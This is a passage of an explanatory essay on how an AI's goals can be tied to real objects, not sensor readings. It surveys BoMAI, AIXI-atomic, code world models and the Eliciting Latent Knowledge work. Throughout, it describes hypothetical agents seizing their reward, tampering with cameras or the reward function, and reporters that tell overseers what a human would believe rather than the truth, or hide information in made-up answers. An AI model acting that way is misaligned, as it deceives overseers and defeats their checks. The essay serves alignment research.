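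BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help less and less, assuming that the true environment is among its hypotheses. To show that it has no incentive to take control, they need a further assumption, for which they offer some empirical support. They treat the agent's world-model as a black box, since it may contain nothing that a person would recognise as a state of the world. If their assumptions hold, an agent can be useful and safe in this sense even though its hypotheses are opaque.

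An operator could ask BoMAI to design a diamond press and reward it according to how good the design looked before the operator left the room. If a flaw showed up only after a year of use, BoMAI's reward would not change. This may be acceptable for designs that an expert can check on the spot, but it does not solve the original diamond task, in which the agent has to act over long periods and in places that no supervisor will ever inspect.

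Operators can get a warning even from opaque hypotheses. Suppose they never give a reward above 0.9. If the agent's hypotheses predict a reward of 1 under some plan, that plan probably involves interfering with the reward, and anyone can see this from the predicted percepts alone. Cohen argues that such an alarm would be useful for shutting the agent down but would not work as a constraint on its planning. An agent that had to avoid setting off the alarm would take control of the reward and set it just below the threshold.

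### Utility functions without rewards

AIXI doesn't need a reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets it maximise any continuous utility function of its history of actions and percepts. "Continuous" here means that the longer the early part of a history is, the more closely it determines the history's utility. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent might earn 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in cycle t, and nothing if it never presses it. It can always earn more by waiting another cycle before pressing, so no policy is best.

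Some hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite number of cycles, so the agent also needs a way to value histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter describe two ways to treat the probability that these hypotheses leave unassigned. The agent can treat it as its chance of dying and assign a utility to each history that ends, or treat it as ignorance about what comes next and plan for the worst case.

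With such a utility function, nobody has to send a reward, so the agent has no reward button to seize. But the history still contains the camera's frames, not the room. If a programmer defined utility as the number of frames that show a diamond, with later frames counting for less, the photograph would again score higher than the press.

Another risk is that an agent will rewrite the function that scores its results. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose that the agent judge future outcomes by its current function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function. Cohen objects that such an agent could still tamper with the observations that the function takes as input. Cohen argues that their remedy for this works only in a known environment, and that nobody can write a perfect model of the real world by hand.

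Because histories include actions, one might also assign zero utility to any history in which the agent deceives itself. This would work in Ring and Orseau's model, where each action has a separate part for the delusion box. But a robot's actions are commands to its motors, and the same commands could pick up a photograph or a hammer, depending on what is in the room. The utility function would need a model of the room to distinguish the two cases.

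### Goals computed from the agent's own model

Bill Hibbard proposed doing this in 2012. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) explains that such an agent avoids the delusion box if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and maximises a utility function that refers to its internal model of the environment, instead of maximising a reward. The paper compares this to how most people avoid addictive drugs because their models of the world predict that addiction would change their motives for the worse.

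In the webcam example, suppose the agent's model has a variable for the number of diamonds in the room, and the press, once built, makes one diamond per cycle. The model predicts 990 good frames and no diamonds if the agent tapes up the photograph, and 400 diamonds if it builds the press. A utility function based on the number of diamonds gives building the press the higher score. Covering the lens with the photograph would also make it harder for the agent to keep its model correct, which could spoil its later plans.

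The model has to be accurate. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but replies that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler problems than self-deception. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is a fair reply for mistakes that soon show up in what the agent observes, but the marbles in the sealed box are a harder case because no observation would ever reveal a wrong count.

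The programmers also have to know where the model represents diamonds, or have a way to find out. This is easy if they designed the model's variables themselves. In brute-force induction, though, a utility function written for one program will misread others. Suppose the function reads the number in cells 500 to 507, which can be anything from 0 to 255. In a program with 90% of the weight, those cells hold the number of diamonds, which will be 20 if the agent builds a press. In a program with the other 10%, they hold the brightness of a lamp. Building the press in the dark has an expected utility of 0.9 × 20 = 18, while turning the lamp up to full has an expected utility of 0.1 × 255 = 25.5. If the agent has time for only one, it turns up the lamp, even though the program with 90% of the weight correctly predicts that this will produce no diamonds.

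## Can the hypotheses be confined to a language with known meanings?

The agent that turned up the lamp went wrong because its programs stored different things in the same cells. Its programmers could avoid this by allowing only hypotheses written in a single format they chose, so that a few lines of code could count the diamonds in any of them. But it is hard to find a format that the search will use as they intended.

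### Universes made only of atoms

Arbital describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, a version of the bounded mixture agent whose programmers know the chemistry of about 1900 but nothing of nuclei or quantum mechanics. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom is a record with a number for its element, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to it. An atom counts as diamond if its number is 6 and its list contains exactly four other carbon atoms.

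To predict the bits from a camera, an agent that models a universe of atoms also needs a *bridging law*, a rule that maps each state of the modelled world to the sensor readings it would produce. Arbital assumes that the programmers supply one. Each simulated universe contains a single computer that runs the agent, and the law translates the simulated light falling on the computer's webcam into bits. Arbital also lets the programmers patch the laws of physics to fit everything they have seen so far, because the classical laws fail even for something as ordinary as the glow of a hot oven.

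The agent weights and tests these universes in the usual way, then chooses the actions that maximise the expected number of diamond atoms. If our universe consisted of such atoms, the agent would be a genuine diamond maximiser and would gain nothing by taping a photograph over the lens.

The trouble starts when the webcam records a quantum experiment:

1. No ordinary arrangement of classical atoms in the laboratory would produce the readings.
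2. A universe with an ordinary laboratory can still fit them if its atoms start in exactly the positions that produce each surprising reading by coincidence. Specifying those positions takes extra bits for every reading.
3. A universe that contains an enormous computer made of atoms can fit them too. The computer simulates quantum physics, works out what the experiment should show, and controls the light that reaches the webcam. It takes many bits to describe, but only once.
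4. With enough readings, the universe with the computer has the shorter description, so it gets most of the weight.

Suppose the ordinary laboratory takes 1 million bits to describe, plus one for each quantum reading, while the universe with the computer takes 3 million bits regardless of the number of readings. The two descriptions are equally long after 2 million readings. After another hundred, the universe with the computer has 2^100 times the weight of the ordinary laboratory. A physicist would conclude instead that matter does not consist of classical atoms, but that hypothesis is not on the agent's list.

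The function that counts diamonds still works, but it counts atoms in the universe outside the simulation. In the agent's best hypothesis, a real diamond on a table is only data in the giant computer's memory. The agent has a reason to make one only if doing so changes how the computer's own atoms are bound. If the computer happened to store each 1 as a carbon atom bound to four others, the agent would favour actions that filled the memory with 1s. Arbital concludes that the agent would try to maximise diamond in the outer universes that might contain such a computer, and that the resulting behaviour is not obvious.

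Arbital also describes the failure as the agent caring only about diamond made of fundamental carbon. An agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks acts exactly like one that considers those universes possible but finds them all equally good. We would want the agent to reinterpret "carbon" as "a nucleus with six protons", but AIXI-atomic has no rule for doing so.

Programmers today could avoid this mistake by starting from quantum physics, but if something more fundamental underlies quantum fields, the agent could fail again in the same way.

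### A good simulation can host a computer too

Even a simulation that models diamond correctly may not be enough. Suppose the programmers write a quantum-chemistry simulation, which calculates how electrons and nuclei behave, and let the search choose only the starting state and the bridging law. The simulation receives no observations while it runs, so the starting state must contain everything needed to predict them. The programmers know how their simulation represents carbon, so they hope to find the diamonds in any state it reaches.

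The search would probably find a different hypothesis, such as one in which the simulated atoms form a working computer running a prediction program, and the bridging law reads the predictions from the computer's memory. The set-up allows this because it doesn't require the bridging law to have anything to do with cameras.

AIXI-atomic needed its giant computer because no direct description in its language fitted the data. Here a roughly correct direct description exists, but it is very long. Chemistry software leaves out gravity, which means a planet can't form from a simple cloud of gas, so the starting state has to describe the planet more or less atom by atom. The software's approximations also make its predictions less accurate. A program on a simulated computer can use better physics and keep track only of what affects the camera.

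The programmers could require the bridging law to read simulated light at a simulated webcam, but a simulated computer could still control a lamp in front of the webcam, as in AIXI-atomic. They could forbid starting states that contain a computer, but they would need a test that detects every mechanism able to do a computer's job. A time limit might not help either, since simulating one computer atom by atom can take fewer steps than simulating a planet that way.

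### When the direct description wins

Any language that can express every program can also express an interpreter for another language. This doesn't mean that the interpreter will win, because it takes up bits of its own. Suppose the shortest interpreter takes c bits, and the shortest program that it can run to predict the data takes s bits. The indirect hypothesis then takes c + s bits, and a direct description of d bits has more weight if

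d < c + s

With c = 20,000 and s = 100,000, the indirect description takes 120,000 bits. A direct description has 2^10,000 times that description's weight if it takes 110,000 bits, and only 2^-10,000 times if it takes 130,000. Choosing a language with known meanings therefore gives direct descriptions an advantage of c bits, the same kind of constant that appears in the invariance theorem. In the chemistry simulation, c includes the layout of a working computer, so it may be large, but the atom-by-atom description of a planet is probably far longer.

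A designer can improve the odds by making computers harder to describe, which raises c, or by adding short ways to describe things in the world, which lowers d. A more drastic option is to weaken the language until it cannot express any interpreter. For example, a convolutional layer in an image-recognition network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so training cannot make it use one filter for a cat on the left and another for a cat on the right. Restrictions like this hold, but a language too weak to express any interpreter may also be too weak to express a good model of the world.

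### Transparent priors

Arbital proposes a *transparent prior*, which gives weight only to hypotheses in a meaningful form but still includes an explanation for every computable series of percepts. It offers dynamic Bayesian networks as an admittedly unrealistic example. A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows that can represent causes and effects, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats this pattern at each moment, with arrows from one moment to the next.

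Suppose a causal network has a variable for "the camera shows a diamond ring", with arrows from "a diamond ring is on the table" and "a photograph of a diamond ring covers the lens". We can follow the arrows back from the image and define a goal function in terms of the ring rather than its image. Nobody knows how to do this with the tape of an arbitrary Turing machine, because nothing on the tape is labeled as a cause.

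But a network can also imitate a Turing machine with a limited tape. It needs one variable for each cell, one for the position of the head and one for the machine's state, with arrows that encode the machine's rules. Following the arrows back from the picture leads only to the contents of cell 507 a moment earlier. Arbital says the approach might fail like this if the network's only natural way to represent the environment is to simulate some other program.

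A richer language might have objects, causal relations and a hierarchy of categories. The hope is that the winning hypothesis would already have a category for diamond, perhaps number 803,844, in a list that the programmers know how to read. To show that such a language works, someone would have to establish four things:

- Some hypotheses in the language predict the percepts well.
- The ones with the most weight describe the world directly instead of running an interpreter.
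- They have a category for diamond and keep one as new data arrive.
- A known procedure can find that category.

The second is especially hard to prove, because it requires showing that no short program predicts the data when run on an interpreter, and no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general. A search that finds no such program doesn't show that the language works, though finding one would show that it fails. With limits on program length and running time, an exhaustive search could determine whether such a program exists for a given set of data, but not for future data.

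A good language would probably also need several levels of detail. Arbital points out that a practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, without modelling the whole aeroplane atom by atom. When the article was written, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such multi-level maps, even with unlimited computing power. As a first exercise, Arbital suggests an agent that learns a simple dynamic Bayesian network and has a goal about the cause of the cause of its sense data. Later versions would introduce new information that changes the model, and then environments where it is ambiguous which part of the model the goal refers to.

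### Modular induction

A more detailed proposal, *modular induction*, limits how much any single part of a hypothesis can do, to try to prevent an interpreter from dominating the hypothesis. It deals only with a motionless world that the learner can see completely, so it doesn't cover physical dynamics or partial observation through a camera.

The simplest version uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change according to fixed rules. Some patterns, called still lifes, never change, such as the beehive, a ring of six live cells. The search goes through all files in a certain format that reproduce the grid, and picks the smallest. A file can list live cells one at a time, or store a pattern once and point to each place where it occurs. Stored patterns can contain pointers to simpler patterns.

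Suppose a grid contains five beehives, and each live cell, pointer or pattern heading takes 10 bits. Listing all thirty live cells takes 300 bits. Storing the beehive once, as a heading and six cells, takes 70 bits, and five pointers to it take another 50, for a total of 120. The shorter file is a small example of a world-model we can inspect, because we can count the beehives by counting the pointers.

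However, the format recognises only exact copies, and no two oak trees match atom for atom. One could let each object differ from a stored prototype and add to the description length the length of the shortest program that turns the prototype into the object. But the shortest description would then store the whole world as one prototype with a single instance, because one big program can share code better than several separate ones.

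The full proposal therefore uses a hierarchy of functions, Γ₀ to Γ_N. Each takes a string of bits and produces an arrangement of atoms or cells. An oak-leaf function might produce an average leaf from an empty string and more unusual leaves from longer strings. Each function may call the ones below it, and the top function produces the whole world. The search minimises

cost = Σ K(Γᵢ | Γ₀, …, Γᵢ₋₁) + ℓ(world)

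where every K(Γᵢ | Γ₀, …, Γᵢ₋₁) must be less than a limit θ. Here K(Γᵢ | Γ₀, …, Γᵢ₋₁) is the length of the shortest program for Γᵢ when it can freely call the lower functions, and ℓ(world) is the length of the string that makes the top function produce the world. The limit is meant to force the search to build complicated things out of simpler ones, as people understand an aeroplane through ideas such as lift and control surfaces.

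One of the functions could still be an interpreter, a universal machine that treats its input string as a program. The formula doesn't limit that string's length, so the string could again contain one big program for everything. Lowering θ might not help, since a 3,000-bit interpreter could be split into four functions of 750 bits. Limiting the length of input strings would rule out worlds with a large part that has no simpler pieces. Nobody has found a restriction that clearly solves this, or a principled way to choose θ.

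### World-models written as source code

Researchers have built systems that learn readable models of small worlds. A language model writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and other software tests the program against what has happened so far. As in brute-force induction, the hypotheses are programs and wrong predictions count against them, but the language model proposes a few candidates instead of trying every possible program. In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), the TheoryCoder system did this for Baba is You, a puzzle game where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. It used GPT-4o to write a model of the game on the first level and didn't have to revise that model until level 5. GPT-o1, a reasoning model working without such a program, failed the first four levels.

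Much of the newer work uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on coloured grids in which the player has to discover what the actions do and what the goal is. Scores depend on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players, whose performance counts as 100%. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had a language model maintain a Python model of each game. A program checked the Python model by replaying every earlier observation, and a controller repeatedly prompted the language model to replace special cases with simpler general rules, as a practical stand-in for a simplicity prior. With GPT-5.5, the system completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%.

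Some earlier systems received a list of the objects in the scene. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) infers the objects and their types from the pixels, and records how each type responds to each action. If pushing a red block sometimes moves it and sometimes doesn't, the system searches for another property that separates the two cases. It can therefore revise its ontology, within limits. It scored 84.3% with GPT-5.5, which scored 0.5% by itself.

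*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) completed all 25 games with Claude Fable 5, scoring 99.2%. The same model scored 58.7% with an ordinary coding tool that let it keep notes and run code. In Schema, the language model writes a program that turns observations into objects and rules, checks it against the full history, and uses it to search for a plan. The system then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction. On the ten hardest games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% when it wrote programs and 58.8% when it described the game in prose instead.

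These programs can grow large without becoming unmanageable. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional puzzle world with 256 rooms, Schema's program had about 2,000 lines after 20,000 actions. At around action 2,600, the system learned that a player on ice slides until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-step route through a different ice maze, and every step went as predicted.

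Running such a program can also be much more reliable than asking a language model what will happen next. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares the two in a simulated software project, scoring plans by features shipped minus penalties for bugs and technical debt. Planning with the program scored 7.5, the same as planning with the true rules. Planning with the language model's own predictions scored 0, below the average of 3.8 for random actions.

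Python can express any program, so the language doesn't prevent interpreters or meaningless variables. The readability comes mostly from the language model, which learned from code that people wrote for other people. A brute-force search for the shortest Python program would not favour helpful names or separate functions. The games are also favourable cases. Their designers built them out of objects and rules, so a short direct description is certain to exist. Nobody knows whether the physical world has a direct description shorter than any program that uses an interpreter. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that programs of this kind are easy to verify and reuse, but that each covers only one environment.

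### Does the code track what its names suggest?

A readable program can still be wrong. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) tested programs that language models had written for board games. One program reproduced every move in a sample of random games but left out a tiebreak rule. That rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. Against an opponent with the true rules, a player using the program won 40.4% of its games, while a player using the true rules won 49.5%. If a random game triggers a rule with probability r, the chance that N random games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. For this rule, that is about 60% with 20 games and 0.6% with 200.

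The language models, two from the GPT-5 family, didn't work out the missing rule when given more examples, even when the tests supplied fresh ones in each round. Aguilar Martín concludes that they were translating the rules they had received, not inferring new ones. In Schema, by contrast, the language model chooses its own experiments and does discover unknown rules.

Another of Aguilar Martín's tests concerns bridging laws. In a version of tic-tac-toe that hides part of the board from the players, a program needs one function for how the board changes and another for what each player can see. When the instructions left out the rule about hiding, the resulting program predicted every change to the board correctly but was right about what a player would see only 2% of the time. The usual check couldn't detect this because it compared only boards. Brute-force induction has the opposite limitation,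 since it checks what the agent sees but not the state of the world behind it.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with reference models, ignoring all names. Five language models each wrote three programs for each of nine simple games, working from descriptions. Of the 135 programs, 134 ran correctly, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference over the first three moves. Most errors were additions. The test is strict, since a program that splits one state into two counts as different even if it would lead to the same decisions.

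*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a particular variable means what its name says. In one task, a program must model a two-jointed robot arm from data that include the joint angles and the fingertip position. Bai and Xiong tried six existing methods, each with three language models. Every resulting program moved the fingertip as if it were a free-floating point instead of calculating its position from the joints, even though the variable had the right name and often the right value one step ahead. Planning with these programs succeeded in at most 49.6% of trials. Adjusting the numbers in the programs could not fix this, because the connection between joints and fingertip was missing. In Bai and Xiong's own method, the language model proposed several different mechanisms, the numbers were fitted separately, and the best program was then revised. This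 method succeeded in every trial with all three language models.

A second language model might not notice a misleading name. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that changing the names in programs, without changing what the programs did, sometimes changed the models' conclusions about them. It is safer to change a variable and run the program again, as with the ring in the drawer. Turning a joint in one of the faulty arm programs would leave the fingertip where it was, whatever the variable was called.

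## Can objects be located by translation, examples or causes?

If a hypothesis can be any program, someone has to find a decoder for it after the search selects it. Inventing a decoder that reports a diamond is easy for any program, so the hard part is choosing the right decoder. Researchers have tried to choose one by comparing the program with a model they already understand, by labelling examples, and by tracing the causes of sensor readings.

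### Carrying a goal from one model to another

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose programmers wrote its first model of the world by hand and defined its goal in terms of that model. The agent then finds a better model, in which the goal is not yet defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and tries to resolve it by finding the closest match between the states of the two models.

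Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The method looks for two maps. The map φ turns a state of the new model into probabilities for the states of the old one, and ψ does the reverse. With good maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. De Blanc looks for the φ and ψ with the lowest total error:

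error = Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over all starting states. The divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. When the true outcome is certain, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the approximation gave to that outcome, the same as a predictor's log loss.

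In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc searched for maps with a simple program that starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best φ from ten runs was:

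| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old places one new place translates to. Each new end place translates to the old place at the same end, and the new middle place is about equally likely to be old place 2 or old place 3. The value of a new place is the average value of the old places it translates to, so the fifth place is worth 1 and the others 0. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been old place 3, the same table would make the new fourth place worth 1 and the middle place worth about 0.5.

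The match is worst in the middle. An agent that steps right from the middle place arrives at the fourth. In the old model, the same step starts from place 2 or 3 and ends at place 3 or 4. Translating this back gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.36, an error of about 1.5 bits.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. If a room has 100 features that can each be present or absent, a model of it has 2^100 states, and a table linking two such models has 2^200 entries, or about 10^60. The method also assumes that the sensors, the possible actions and the length of a time step stay the same.

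Even with unlimited computing power to handle the large tables, the lowest-error map can be wrong. Suppose the old model has only two states, "diamond" and "no diamond", and assumes that the camera shows whatever is there. The new model adds a third state, in which there is no diamond but a photograph of one covers the lens. The correct translation of this state is "no diamond", but the old model gives zero probability to the camera showing a diamond in that case, so the correct translation has infinite error. The lowest-error map therefore has to count the photograph at least partly as a diamond. The programmers could add photographs to the old model, but they would also have to think of every other way to fool the camera.

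Arbital calls the general task *utility rebinding*. AIXI-atomic, for example, had no way to rebind its goal from carbon atoms to nuclei. One suggestion is to describe carbon by its structure, as something that is made of six particles of one kind and six of another and can bind to four things like itself. A program could then search each new model for whatever fits the description. Whoever writes the program would still need to know roughly how the model represents parts and bonds.

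Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that rebinding is several problems of unequal difficulty. Sometimes the new model only adds detail, as when physicists discovered that atoms have parts. In other cases, the old and new categories may not correspond at all, or the goal may refer to nothing, like the goal of finding the sister of someone who has none. De Blanc's method would return a best map even then.

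### Pictures, labels and their causes

Programmers could also teach the agent by example. A teacher puts objects in front of the webcam and presses a button whenever one is a diamond. As Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* explains, the teacher means to label a cause of the webcam's pixels, not the pixels themselves. An agent that learned a concept of pixels could meet its goal with a photograph of a diamond.

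In this approach, "diamond" means the common cause of the labelled pictures. To find that cause, the agent needs a model that represents causes, such as a causal network, because nothing on the tape of an arbitrary Turing machine is marked as a cause.

Even with a causal model, we still have to choose which of the labels' many causes to treat as the object. For example, someone puts a diamond on the table, light from it reaches the teacher's eye, the teacher decides it is a diamond, and a finger presses the button. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a similar chain for strawberries and argues that the later links fit the labels better than the strawberry does. If the teacher slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, no fact about strawberries explains the label, but a model of the control room does.

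Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, and a detailed model of the teacher can predict which ones. The hypothesis that the button means "diamond", with random mistakes, loses about 81,000 bits over a million labels. The hypothesis that it means "whatever makes the teacher press the button" does better if the model of the teacher takes fewer bits than that. More labels of the same kind only help the wrong hypothesis. As with the magic meter, experiments would only confirm that the label comes from the button.

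The programmers might forbid the concept from using the agent's model of the teacher. Arbital warns that the same information could reappear as a very complicated property of the object that happens to be shared by everything that would fool the teacher. A more cautious agent could stay close to its training examples, such as by always buying strawberries of the same brand from the same supermarket. That may work for one strawberry, but an agent meant to fill the universe with diamond has to go far beyond its examples.

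### The translator and the simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) state this difficulty most sharply in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their example, an AI operates a vault's machinery to guard a diamond. A predictor takes a camera's recording so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

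Some plans would produce a good video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to use labelled examples to train a *reporter*, a decoder that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares two reporters. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and reports where it is. The *human simulator* looks only at the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. If people label only the cases they understand, both reporters give the same answers in training. But if a thief steals the diamond and hides the theft with a perfect fake picture, the translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond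 is still there, while the simulator answers "yes".

A preference for simple decoders favours the translator only if the predictor's concepts are close enough to ours. The translator gets longer as those concepts move further from ours, while the length of the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, depends only on the human. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits. If the predictor models solid objects, the translator might take 100,000 bits, so a simplicity prior strongly favours it. If the predictor models quantum fields and the translator takes 1.5 million bits, the same prior gives the simulator 2^500,000 times as much weight.

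Christiano and colleagues also tried to create labels that the simulator would get wrong. Someone who plans a trick can label it correctly even if onlookers would miss it. But a reporter that simulates a better-informed person would also get these cases right, and could still miss tricks that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more, or people could adopt the best predictive model a search can find. But in the worst case, that model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and people still need to find a decoder.

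Penalising slow reporters runs into a similar problem. A direct translator can save time by reading the diamond's location as soon as the predictor has computed it, without waiting for the finished video. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops there and answers that the diamond is safe finishes sooner than the direct translator.

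In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, and gives a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. One proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state changes only slightly. If a thief raises a false screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, a human simulator's answer will jump when the screen becomes too fast to see. But a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

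Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could do well by encoding that state in its answers, for example in made-up details about the far side of the moon that nobody can check.

These counterexamples show only that each method fails for some possible predictor. ARC deliberately chose a strict standard, under which a method must work for every possible predictor, and the predictors people train may be easier to handle. The standard suits brute-force induction well because the search can select a program of any form.

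### Causes without a judge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried to avoid human labels by looking for why certain sensor readings occur together. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through an example from the Game of Life, where a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal, so a glider that passes A reaches B 100 steps later. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often.

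The observers don't know the rules of the game. They train a model that reproduces the readings, then search it for an explanation of the excess. Suppose the model fills a grid at random and applies the rules of the game. One explanation would be that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, nothing blocks the glider, and it passes both sensors. To find out whether a glider caused a new pair of readings, a program checks whether those events happened in the model. A machine built to trigger both sensors would not count, because the explanation accounts for almost all of the excess without them.

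This comes closer than labelling to what the diamond goal needs, since the decoder's target is a cause of the readings rather than someone's opinion. But the method can reject real gliders. In the explanation it uses, gliders appear by chance, so the explanation no longer fits if the glider came from a *glider gun*, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. ARC hopes to fix this by looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider itself rather than its origin. ARC is unsure whether this will work, and the method still needs a formal theory of what counts as an explanation.

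ARC expects that its approach would not count an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry as a strawberry. A normal strawberry has its colour, seeds and flavour together because it grew from a strawberry plant, while the copy has them because of a copying machine. Diamond may be an easier case. Its hardness and how it bends light both come from the arrangement of its atoms, so that arrangement could be their latest common cause, whether the diamond formed underground or in a press.

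### Later evidence

Experiments with language models suggest that a translator can sometimes succeed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer truthfully when a question mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The researchers used only easy questions that mentioned Alice to train *probes*, simple functions that read an answer from a model's internal activity. On hard questions that mentioned Bob, the probes recovered the truth to a significant extent, even though the model's own answers were wrong. But the researchers had already decided which questions had true answers, and the models had learned from human text. Brute-force search gives no reason to expect that a program it finds will store answers in a form that a simple function can read.

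Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove theorems about the contrast between the two reporters. They represent the environment as a network of causes and call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. An agent that sees only temperature, rainfall and wind might, for example, have to say whether the sun was shining, which its trainers cannot check directly. If the judge makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all conditions will copy the judge's answers instead of being honest. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among optimal agents may still produce one that copies the judge.

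The second theorem holds because honest and copying agents behave the same in training, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the agent or favour some agents for another reason. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its trainers divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, they note, it may be hard even to define an honest answer when the agent's model has nothing that corresponds to the question.

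*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with judges of varying quality and telling it each time how good the judge is. After training, people would ask it for answers that satisfy an ideal judge. This could draw out knowledge the model doesn't show to weaker judges. But no ideal judge takes part in training, so the labels also fit a model that takes "ideal" to mean the best human judge it has seen.

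### Would a general method prove too much?

Suppose someone found an automatic method that works for any good predictor. Given labels for a limited set of easy cases, it produces a decoder that never reports a diamond where there is none and correctly reports one in at least one case outside the set. The programmers can then add the new cases to the easy set, train a new predictor and repeat. If the method keeps working, the process can stop only when the set includes every case.

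Labels for a few plain facts would then be enough to extend a concept to every situation, however strange, which seems implausible because extending a concept often depends on what people want from it. Suppose a machine turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirror-image diamond would be just as good as the original. Labels for whether ordinary dogs are healthy and ordinary diamonds are in their vaults don't seem to contain the information that this change matters for a dog but not for a diamond.

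The argument does not reach a contradiction. Each round needs a new predictor whose internal states make a better decoder possible, and at some point no such predictor may exist. The process could also end with a decoder that classifies the clear cases and answers "unclear" for the rest. An agent that protects a diamond can then choose plans that keep the diamond in the clear cases.

A guarantee that covers every case therefore looks doubtful, but one limited to clear cases might be possible. The definition of diamond settles more cases than the definition of a healthy dog, but not all of them. Arbital gives the example of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and compares the question of whether it should count to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Such questions are partly about what we care about, so no decoder could answer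 them from the agent's model alone.

### Is the diamond a misleading example?

Christiano had earlier objected to this framing of the problem. In the comments on Arbital's article, he argued that an agent should learn what words refer to from its perceptions instead of receiving a hard-coded definition. He called the problem "an artifact of the toy example of diamond-maximization", because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it.

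If an agent can learn what a "programmer" is while it believes in atoms, it can use the same method after it starts to believe in quantum fields, so it would not need a separate step to translate its goals. Christiano added that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies AI risk, had independently made a similar objection. The people Christiano asked at MIRI defended the problem with a subtler argument that he had never seen in print.

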